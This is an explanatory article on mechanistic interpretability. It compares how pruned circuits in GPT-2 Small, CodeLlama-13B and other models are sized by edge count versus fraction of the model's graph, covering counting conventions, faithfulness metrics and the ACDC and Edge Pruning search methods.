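# Absolute and Fractional Size of Pruned Circuits in Large Language Models

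## What a circuit is and the two ways to state its size

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for a circuit, the small part of the model that is enough to reproduce that behaviour. A circuit consists of some of the model's components and some of the connections, or edges, between them. Researchers give its size either as a number of edges or as a fraction of all the edges in the model.

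A circuit's edge count and its share of the model's edges can rank two circuits in opposite order. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, that keeps 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges, or about 0.03%. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a model less than a hundredth of the size, that keeps 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. The CodeLlama circuit has about fifteen times as many edges as the GPT-2 circuit but is about one-eighth as large as a fraction of its model. The two circuits perform different tasks and were found with different search methods, so this pair alone cannot establish how circuit size changes with model size.

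### The model as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. Each input token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding, which the model updates layer by layer. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

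The components communicate through one shared channel, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each component reads its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream does no processing of its own, so a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, unless something in between has cancelled it.

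Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, each term's contribution can be examined separately, and the model can be treated as a graph. Each component is a node, and an earlier node's contribution to a later node's input is an edge. In the notation of Bhaskar and colleagues, the output of component i is y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)), where y_0 is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. Each term in the brackets corresponds to one incoming edge. Edges are not parameters, so a model with 13 billion parameters can have fewer than 4 million edges.

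Since every node feeds every node downstream of it, edges far outnumber nodes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, treating the three inputs of each attention head (query, key and value) as separate destinations. Researchers can also make single neurons the nodes, or give each component a separate node for every token position, and each choice changes the total.

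### How to take an edge out

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced for GPT-2 Small. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". To solve it, the model has to detect that John appears twice and output the other name.

To test a circuit for this task, one also needs a corrupted input, a slightly changed prompt with a different right answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the prompt ends in "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". The test then goes as follows:

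1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node.
2. Run it again on the original prompt. Wherever an edge lies outside the circuit, feed the receiving node the stored output of the sending node in place of its current one.
3. Compare the logits of "Mary" and "John" at the end.

Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node v in the second run as the sum, over all edges e from a node u to v, of i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u. Here i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit contains every edge, this is the ordinary model run on the original prompt, and if it contains none, it is the ordinary model run on the corrupted prompt. The output z_u can differ from what u would output in an undisturbed run, because the input to u may be partly corrupted.

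In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, "name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads steer them away from the name that occurs twice. If an edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover lies outside the circuit, the name mover receives that edge's signal from the prompt in which Mary is the repeated name. This signal steers it away from Mary, the right answer. If the model's preference for Mary drops, the edge matters for the task. An edge that only carries the fact that the sentence needs a noun next would have the same content on both prompts, so replacing it would change nothing.

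The 99.97% of CodeLlama's edges outside the circuit stay in place during the test and supply everything the two prompts have in common, including grammar. A small fraction therefore means that few edges carry the difference between the prompts, not that the model could write the sentence with only 0.03% of its edges.

Researchers could also set the missing activations to zero or to their average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues used averages, reasoning that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an activation's usual level. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure, and that varying the procedure substantially changed a given circuit's score.

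### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. It has two common forms.

One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's and the circuit's probability distributions over the next token. It is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability under the full model and q is its probability under the circuit. The sum is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Conmy and colleagues average it over a set of prompts and use the average in their method, ACDC, to decide which edges to drop. For comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues give 0.69 as the divergence of a random choice between the two names in IOI. Some researchers convert the divergence to a score on which 1 is a perfect match; *MechRL* (2026) divides it by a reference divergence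 and subtracts the result from 1.

The other form starts from a score for the task. In IOI this is usually the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Let b be the full model's score on the original prompts, b′ its score on the corrupted prompts, and m the circuit's score. Faithfulness is then (m − b′) / (b − b′), the share of the gap between the two baselines that the circuit recovers. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) use the same ratio in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* and point out that the best value is 1, which the whole graph would get. GPT-2 Small has heads that lower the score of the right name, so a circuit that leaves them out can exceed 1 and fail to match the full model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore treats recovering task performance and matching the model's behaviour, good or bad, as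 separate goals.

The baseline b′ depends on the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small on IOI. If the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the names, b′ should be near −3.56. Hanna and colleagues instead use a third name, such as Sally, which leaves John and Mary about equally likely and b′ near 0. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 would then score about 85% with the swapped name and 70% with the third one. At an acceptance threshold of 80%, the same circuit would be large enough with the swapped name but too small with the third one.

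KL divergence and the recovered share can also give different results for the same circuit. In IOI, GPT-2 Small gives the right name a mean probability of 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens. The logit difference compares only the right name with the wrong one, while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. A circuit could recover the full preference for Mary over John and still get the rest of the distribution wrong.

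### Absolute and fractional size

The absolute size of a circuit is the number of edges in it. Its fractional size is that number divided by the graph size, which is the number of edges in the whole model under a stated way of counting. Sparsity is 1 minus the fractional size. The CodeLlama circuit with 1,041 edges has a sparsity of 99.97%, so its fractional size is about 0.03%.

Sparsity figures near 100% are easy to misread. An increase of 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, removes nine out of ten remaining edges. Rounding can also hide differences of hundreds of edges in a large model. In CodeLlama-13B, 0.01 percentage points is 387 edges, so any circuit with between about 970 and 1,355 edges would round to 99.97%. In GPT-2 Small, 0.01 percentage points is three edges.

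The fraction also depends on the denominator the researcher chooses. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads, which they report as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The same 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads. The count also depends on the unit, since 26 heads and 26 edges are not comparable amounts, but it does not change when a researcher represents the rest of the graph differently.

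Some studies test more edges than they count. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish tests that keep only the selected edges from tests that keep every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. In their experiments on five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the looser test raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by as much as 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score therefore applies to a circuit of the stated size only if the test kept the same edges that were counted.

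### The tasks

Most measurements of circuit size use IOI or one of four other narrow tasks with a clear right answer. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32, and in the corrupted prompt the first year ends in 01. In the gendered pronoun task, the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he", and the corrupted prompt has a name of the other gender. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to produce a verb that fits the subject, such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" or "is" after the corrupted "The key on the cabinet". In Boolean expressions, the task for CodeLlama-13B, the model has to evaluate logical formulas such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" as true or false.

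Models as small as GPT-2 Small can do the first four tasks, which makes it possible to compare circuits across model sizes. But tasks this easy provide little evidence about the size of circuits for difficult ones.

### The smallest circuit found

Researchers often define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model on a task. In practice, no method guarantees that the circuit it finds in a language model is the smallest possible. GPT-2 Small has 2^32,491 subsets of edges, too many to try, and there is reason to doubt that a shortcut exists. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They also proved that it is hard to get reliably close to the smallest size. Their proofs cover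 the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. Trained transformers might be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this.

ACDC avoids the problem by testing edges one at a time and dropping each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example in which such a search stops before finding the smallest circuit. Suppose three nodes compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the output is their exclusive-or (XOR). Two equal inputs to XOR cancel out, so the output is x₂. Removing any single node changes the output, so a search that tries one node at a time keeps all three. But removing both copies of x₁ together leaves a one-node circuit that still outputs x₂.

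Hadad and colleagues have algorithms that prove circuits minimal, under several definitions of varying strictness, but they ran them on small image classifiers. In a network for handwritten digits, certifying circuits of about 16 neurons took about ten minutes each, compared with a third of a second for an ordinary search. The verification software behind the proofs does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

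For language models, then, a reported size is an upper bound that can be loose. On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit that was as faithful as ACDC's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. They also ran their method, Edge Pruning, on GPT-2 Small from twelve random starting points. The resulting circuits were similar in size and faithfulness, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges.

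The size also depends on how closely the researcher wants the circuit to match the full model. Tigges and colleagues set a faithfulness target of 80% of the model's performance and search for the smallest circuit that reaches it, trying sizes between one edge and 5% of the graph. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85%. With Edge Pruning, the researcher instead sets a target sparsity and accepts whatever faithfulness the resulting circuit achieves. This method produced the 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B, which has an accuracy of 79.25% on the Boolean expressions, compared with 82% for the full model.

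## How the number of possible edges depends on the model's architecture

The 1,041-edge circuit contains 0.03% of CodeLlama-13B's almost 3.9 million edges. The model's total depends on the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer and a few decisions about what counts as a separate edge.

### Deriving the count

In a model with L layers and H heads per layer, the nodes that send information are the embedding, the heads and the MLP blocks. The nodes that receive it are the heads, the MLP blocks and the final step that computes the logits.

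Many studies follow Conmy and colleagues in giving each attention head three inputs, the query, key and value. Matching queries against keys determines which token positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from those positions. An earlier component can affect each input separately, so it has three edges to the head. The edge count leaves out the fixed links from a head's three inputs to its output.

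The number of possible edges also depends on the order of computation within a layer. In GPT-2, as Wang and colleagues set out in pseudocode, all the heads in a layer receive the same input, and the MLP block runs after them. Heads in the same layer therefore have no edges to one another, but each has an edge to that layer's MLP block.

Before the first layer, only the embedding has written to the residual stream. Every layer then adds H + 1 senders, so a layer with l layers before it can read from 1 + l(H + 1) of them. Adding this up over all layers gives

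S = L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2.

Each of these S pairings of a sender with a later layer contributes 3H edges to the layer's heads and one to its MLP block. There are also LH edges from heads to the MLP block of their own layer, and L(H + 1) + 1 edges from all the senders to the logits. The graph size is therefore

(3H + 1)S + LH + L(H + 1) + 1.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so S is 12 + 13 · 66 = 870. The three parts of the formula are 37 · 870 = 32,190, 144, and 157. They add up to 32,491, which matches the count Hanna and colleagues give.

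For large models the formula is close to 1.5L²H², so doubling either the layers or the heads per layer roughly quadruples the number of possible edges. The approximation is 4% too low for GPT-2 Small and 1% too low for CodeLlama-13B. The table applies the full formula to these two models, GPT-2 XL and Meta's Llama-3-8B. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) lists the layers and heads of GPT-2 XL.

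| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | S | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 12 | 12 | 870 | 32,491 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 25 | 29,376 | 2,235,025 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 32 | 16,400 | 1,592,881 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 13 billion | 40 | 40 | 32,020 | 3,877,661 |

Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million possible edges for CodeLlama-13B in their text, which agrees with the formula, but 3,872,820 in their results table. The table's count is 4,841 lower than the formula's, which is exactly the number of edges that leave the embedding (4,800 to the heads, 40 to the MLP blocks and one to the logits). Leaving these edges out raises the fractional size of the 1,041-edge circuit from 0.02685% to 0.02688%.

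### Width adds no edges

GPT-2 XL has less than a fifth of the parameters of Llama-3-8B but 40% more edges. Most of Llama's extra parameters come from its greater width, which is the length of the list of numbers that the residual stream holds for each token (4,096 in Llama-3-8B and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL). Extra width makes the lists sent over each edge longer without adding edges, and an MLP block counts as one node however many neurons it contains.

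The Pythia models, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text at different sizes, show this more cleanly. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b both have 24 layers of 16 heads, and the second is twice as wide. Makou and colleagues give both the same graph size, 80,581 edges. Pythia-1b has only 16 layers of 8 heads, so its graph has 10,009 edges, about an eighth as many as that of the smaller Pythia-410m. (These totals use a coarser way of counting than the formula above, but the same one for all three models.)

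Parameter count is thus a poor guide to the number of possible edges. A plot of fractional circuit size against parameter count would have a bump at Pythia-1b even if all the circuits had the same number of edges. For example, a 500-edge circuit would contain 0.6% of the possible edges in Pythia-410m, 5% in Pythia-1b and 0.6% in Pythia-1.4b.

### What happens to a circuit of constant size

If a task took exactly 500 edges in every model, those edges would make up 1.5% of GPT-2 Small's graph and 0.013% of CodeLlama-13B's. The fraction would fall by a factor of about 119 only because CodeLlama's graph has about 119 times as many edges. The circuits would be the same size, but someone who saw only the fractions might conclude that the larger model is far more selective about which parts it uses.

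Even in a small model, most of the possible edges in the denominator may have little to do with the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which studied how much circuits vary with the search settings, compared many circuits from GPT-2 Small and found that only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The other 32,027 edges affected the circuits' fractional sizes only by increasing the denominator.

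If the fraction of possible edges that belong to the circuit falls by less than the graph grows, the number of edges in the circuit has risen. For example, CodeLlama-13B has 119 times as many possible edges as GPT-2 Small, but the fraction in its circuit is only 8 times smaller, because its circuit has 1,041 edges and the one in GPT-2 Small has 68.

A circuit can have more edges in a larger model, yet make up a smaller fraction of the possible edges, even if the larger model doesn't work differently. Bhaskar and colleagues note that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, and CodeLlama-13B has 1,640, about 10.5 times as many. If a circuit involved the same share of the nodes in both models, with the same number of incoming edges at each node, it would have about 10.5 times as many edges in CodeLlama, but its fractional size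 would be about one-eleventh as large. The pattern often reported for large models is therefore also what one would expect if circuits grew in proportion to the number of components.

The denominator can mislead in the same way when the units are features instead of edges. Features are patterns of activity that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, one given ordinary further training and one trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its inputs. On IOI, the ordinary version needed 343 of its 1,612 active features to account for 90% of the total attribution, and the robust version needed 276 of 1,196. The ordinary version therefore needed more features, even though they were a smaller share of its active features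 (21% against 23%). Elimadi concludes that a share does not measure how much a person has to inspect.

### Other ways of counting

Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads, just like GPT-2 Small, but Makou and colleagues give it 11,467 edges instead of 32,491. A small part of the difference is real. In Pythia models the heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel, both reading the stream as it stood at the start of the layer, so the 144 edges from heads to their own layer's MLP block do not exist. The other 20,880 missing edges come from the counting. The totals of Makou and colleagues match a graph that merges query, key and value, so that a sender has one edge to a head and not three. The graph size is then

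(H + 1)S + L(H + 1) + 1,

which reproduces their figures for all five models. With separate queries, keys and values, Pythia-160m would have 32,347 edges, almost the same as GPT-2 Small.

Papers report several totals for GPT-2 Small. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) count 10,296 possible edges in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method traces what makes a head attend to a particular token, and their formula, L(H + 1)(L − 1)H/2, pairs every head and MLP block with every head in a later layer. It leaves out the embedding and all edges into MLP blocks or the logits. They also give a finer count that separates 64 directions along which a signal can enter a head, which raises the total to 658,944.

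*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts only connections between heads, with separate queries, keys and values, and finds 28,512 edges in GPT-2 Small. At the low end, Senthil Kumar's *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 2,041 edges in the same model, because it treats each head as a separate sender but has all the heads in a layer share one input. Counted this way, Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 36 layers of 32 heads, has 43,993 edges, compared with about 2.02 million under the formula with three inputs per head.

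The total can also go up, as in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), which gives every component a separate node at each token position and adds edges between heads at different positions. GPT-2 Small then has about 593,000 edges on one version of IOI, and Llama-3-8B has 25.7 million. The total now depends on prompt length as well as the model, because longer prompts have more positions. Llama-3-8B has 33.8 million edges on one set of sentences from WinoBias, a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns.

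The next table shows how these choices change the fractional size of a 500-edge circuit in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

| What counts as an edge | Source | Graph size | Fractional size of 500 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate node for each token position (IOI) | *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* | about 593,000 | 0.08% |
| Three inputs per head | Bhaskar and colleagues | 32,491 | 1.5% |
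| Three inputs per head, heads only | *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | 28,512 | 1.8% |
| One input per head, parallel MLP blocks (Pythia-160m) | Makou and colleagues | 11,467 | 4.4% |
| Edges into later heads only | Franco and colleagues | 10,296 | 4.9% |
| One attention input per layer | Senthil Kumar | 2,041 | 24.5% |

### Shared key and value heads

Many newer models save memory by letting several heads use the same keys and values. Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, each of which serves four query heads. The edge count of 1,592,881 in the first table is calculated as if every query head had its own key and value inputs.

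One can also count each shared input once. With G sets of keys and values per layer, a layer has H + 2G attention inputs where it had 3H before, and the graph size becomes

(H + 2G + 1)S + LH + L(H + 1) + 1.

This gives Llama-3-8B 805,681 edges, about half the earlier figure. The totals for GPT-2 XL and CodeLlama-13B stay the same because these models have no shared heads. GPT-2 XL now has 2.8 times as many edges as Llama-3-8B.

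Either count is defensible. The model computes a shared key only once, so a change to its input reaches all four query heads together, which supports counting a single edge. But a researcher can copy the key for each query head and corrupt the copies separately. This supports counting four edges, because it distinguishes a sender that matters to one head from a sender that matters to all four.

Published papers use both versions of the formula. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which matches the formula with separate keys and values for each query head. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how adding a vector to the residual stream makes a model refuse requests, gives 8,790 edges for Gemma 2 2B, 124,441 for Llama 3.2 3B and 195,865 for Qwen 3 8B. These totals match the formula with shared inputs, but only for 11, 16 and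 16 layers, although the models have 26, 28 and 36, possibly because the graph begins where the vector enters the model. As a result, Qwen 3 8B is listed with about half as many edges as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and one per cent of the graph is 1,959 edges for Qwen and 3,867 for Llama.

### Converting fractions to counts

Since the denominators differ this much, a comparison between papers should start by multiplying each fraction by the graph size that paper used. If a paper does not describe its convention, readers can often identify it by comparing the stated total with the formulas.

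Converting sparsity to edge counts also matters when comparing circuits within a single paper. *EAP-GP* (2025) introduces a variant of attribution patching, which estimates every edge's effect from gradients, and reports its circuits in GPT-2 Small, Medium and XL by sparsity. With three inputs per head, a sparsity of 98.1% leaves about 620 edges in GPT-2 Small, 4,400 in GPT-2 Medium and 42,500 in GPT-2 XL. Most of the circuits had too many edges for a figure of reasonable size, so the paper draws only Greater-Than circuits at 99.9% sparsity. That sparsity leaves 32 edges in GPT-2 Small and 2,235 in GPT-2 XL.

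Edge counts from different graphs need careful comparison, because one edge can represent different amounts of a circuit. Where a head's query, key and value share one input, an edge into the head can represent one, two or three edges in a graph that separates them. In Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 Small, an edge into a layer's attention can represent up to 36. A count from a coarse graph therefore gives only a range for the count in a finer one.

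When a circuit was worked out by hand, someone also has to decide which edges its verbal description implies. Conmy and colleagues had to do this for a published Greater-Than circuit, in which certain middle-layer heads take their queries from all earlier layers. If they had included all of those connections, they would have made up more than half of the circuit's edges. They kept only those from early MLP blocks, and their version has 262 edges.

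## Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small and CodeLlama-13B

The 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B came from Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues developed to replace ACDC. Both methods look for a small set of edges that keeps the KL divergence from the full model low. They differ in how they search and in what determines the circuit's size, which matters when comparing their edge counts.

### ACDC's search

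ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. As Conmy and colleagues describe it, the search repeats these steps:

1. Go to the next node, starting with the output and moving towards the input.
2. Pick an edge into that node and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence from the full model, averaged over a set of prompts. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ compared with the current circuit, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
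4. Do the same for every other edge into the node, then move on.

Each decision depends on the removals before it, so the order matters. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tried the heads within a layer in ascending order instead of their usual descending order.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, because a thousand removals could together raise the divergence by almost 1,000τ. A researcher therefore can't tell in advance how large or how faithful the circuit will be. In a four-layer model with 1,377 edges, a threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2, while a threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of about 0.004 left 443 edges. (Conmy and colleagues give the full graph 32,923 edges, 432 more than the formula for three inputs per head. That is exactly the number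 of fixed links from the heads' inputs to their outputs, so a few of the 443 may be such links.)

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every edge. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Small with one H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU, it took 5.2 hours for 200 IOI prompts and 11.3 hours for 400. CodeLlama-13B has 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small, and each run takes about 100 times as much computation. If the time grew in proportion to both, the 200-prompt search would take about seven years on one GPU.

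### How Edge Pruning works

Edge Pruning adjusts all the edges at once. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and changes the masks by gradient descent while the model's own parameters stay fixed. An edge with mask w carries

w · y + (1 − w) · y′,

where y is the sender's current output and y′ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 corrupts it completely. Values in between have no place in a finished circuit, but they make it possible to calculate how the divergence would change if a mask moved slightly up or down. Gradient descent needs this information, and a simple choice between keeping and removing an edge doesn't supply it.

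With masks, each component needs its own mixture of clean and corrupted outputs, so a single running sum in the residual stream is not enough. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store every output separately and compute a new weighted sum for each component's input. By the last layer of CodeLlama-13B, this means storing 1,600 outputs for every token.

The list takes up a lot of memory. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports that on GPT-2, Edge Pruning used 33 GB, while a method that masks nodes and keeps the ordinary residual stream used 6 GB.

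During training, Edge Pruning draws each mask at random from a "hard concrete" distribution, which can produce exact zeros and ones. Otherwise, many masks might settle near 0.5, and rounding them would change what the circuit does. The method draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so a draw below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and a draw above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. For each edge, gradient descent learns one parameter that shifts the draws towards 0 or 1.

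**The sparsity term.** Minimising the divergence alone would favour keeping every edge, since the full graph has a divergence of 0. Edge Pruning therefore adds a Lagrangian term, a penalty whose strength changes during training:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here s is the current sparsity and t is the target. The program adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ by gradient ascent, so the penalty grows while the sparsity is below the target. On GPT-2 Small, a run has 3,000 steps, and the target rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues set it as high as 1.1 for GPT-2 Small and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B. Sparsity cannot exceed 1, but a target above 1 keeps the penalty growing, which favors removing more edges.

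High sparsities were hard to reach with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node. It multiplies the masks of all the edges leaving that node, so a node mask of 0 removes them all together.

After training, Edge Pruning averages all the masks to decide what share to keep, then searches for the cut-off that rounds that share of masks up to 1. This cut-off is usually between 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher can also choose a cut-off that leaves an exact number of edges.

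One run on CodeLlama-13B therefore ended with 1,041 edges under strong pressure to remove them, but the task does not suddenly become impossible at that number.

### Circuits in GPT-2 Small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on IOI, Greater-Than and gendered pronouns. They tested each circuit on prompts not used in the search, which earlier studies had not done. They used two versions of IOI, one with a single sentence template and a harder one with 30. For the harder version, they searched with 200 prompts and tested on 36,084.

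Edge Pruning's advantage was largest on the 30-template version. Its circuit with about 390 edges (98.8% sparsity) was as faithful as ACDC's with about 1,040 (96.8% sparsity). When both methods kept about 1,100 edges, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25, while ACDC's had 0.92, which is worse than choosing randomly between the two names. The two methods were much closer on pronouns and single-template IOI. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that these tasks are simple enough that testing edges one by one works well.

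Edge Pruning took 46 minutes with 200 prompts and 51 minutes with 100,000. *PAHQ* (2025), which introduces a faster version of ACDC, points out that the time barely grows because the number of training steps is fixed. With 32 prompts per step, a run uses at most 96,000 prompts. The timings therefore don't show how long Edge Pruning would need to converge on a larger dataset.

The smallest circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues describe for GPT-2 Small have about 75 edges for Greater-Than (99.77% sparsity) and about 68 for pronouns (99.79% sparsity). The researchers chose these circuits for their diagrams because the better ones had too many edges to draw. The 68-edge circuit ranks the right pronoun above the wrong one only 55% of the time, against 50% by chance, and makes the same prediction as the full model 64% of the time. The Greater-Than circuit has a KL divergence of 0.40.

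Circuits with a few hundred edges perform much better. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 and reports the percentage of edges removed. On a graph of 32,491 edges, those percentages leave about 364 edges for pronouns, with an accuracy of 98.8%, and about 406 for Greater-Than, with a KL divergence of 0.04. The test prompts differ somewhat from the original ones, but the performance gap is large enough to suggest that 68 edges are too few for pronouns when using Edge Pruning.

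For IOI, the same rerun left about 1,700 edges, more than four times as many as the 390-edge circuit. These edges are only 5% of the graph, but they involve 82 of the 144 heads and all 12 MLP blocks.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report a third IOI result in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They ran Edge Pruning at 22 sparsity targets, with three random seeds each and 13,000 prompts. For each seed, they took the smallest circuit that was faithful enough to recover at least 85% of the logit difference on separate validation prompts. These circuits had 256, 268 and 268 edges. Under the same rule, EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching, needed 6,498 edges. They also tested a 402-edge ACDC circuit for reference, but did not select it by this rule.

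Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the circuits also reproduced the model's mistakes. GPT-2 Small ranks the wrong name higher on only 0.9% of their IOI prompts, so a circuit can miss almost every error and still score well on average. The Edge Pruning circuits reproduced between 11% and 18% of the errors, depending on what replaced the missing activations, while the 6,498-edge circuit reproduced between 42% and 51%.

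Small circuits miss some of the model's errors at least partly because they leave out components that contribute to them. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. About 260 edges may therefore be enough to explain how GPT-2 Small usually succeeds at IOI, but not why it sometimes fails.

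### Circuits in CodeLlama-13B

For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues chose Boolean expressions, a task from BBH, a collection of difficult problems. The original set has only 250 examples, so they wrote a program to generate 3,840 for the search and 3,070 for testing. Each expression contains three to six True or False values, with brackets nested up to three deep.

Bhaskar and colleagues used a version of CodeLlama-13B trained to follow instructions, and gave it the task in two ways. In the instruction prompt, they told the model to evaluate the expression as True or False. In the few-shot prompt, they gave no instruction, only three solved examples followed by the expression to evaluate. They searched for one circuit with each kind of prompt to find out whether the model uses the same mechanism in both cases.

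Each search ran for about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours, compared with about 45 minutes on a single GPU for GPT-2 Small. Each of these longer searches took 6,000 steps with one prompt per step, and used an additional penalty to encourage the removal of nodes as well as edges. The table shows how the two circuits and their shared edges performed. "Match" is the percentage of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

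| Circuit | Edges | Fraction of graph | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Match, instruction | Match, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 100% | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 0.027% | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 0.038% | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 0.017% | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

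Both circuits come within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find them, but they match its individual answers less closely. The instruction circuit gives a different answer from the full model on 10% of the prompts, but its accuracy is only 2.75 points lower because some of those changes turn wrong answers into right ones.

The same figures give a lower limit on the share of the model's errors that the circuit repeats. At least 2.75 of the 10 points of disagreement must be prompts that the full model got right and the circuit got wrong. That leaves at most 7.25 points where the full model was wrong and the circuit answered differently. Since the full model is wrong on 18% of the prompts, the circuit repeats at least 60% of its errors. The same calculation gives at least 37% for the few-shot circuit. Both are well above the 11% to 18% that Zhang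 and colleagues found for Edge Pruning on IOI, though errors are much more common on Boolean expressions and the search had more chance to learn from them.

The few-shot circuit has 423 more edges than the instruction circuit, yet it is less accurate on instruction prompts. Extra edges help only if they are relevant to the prompts being tested. The 653 edges that the two circuits share still reach 72.5% accuracy on instruction prompts, so removing the other 37% of the instruction circuit lowers accuracy by less than seven points. Someone who accepts 72% accuracy could therefore report a circuit of 653 edges for the same model and task.

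### Does the larger model's circuit have more edges?

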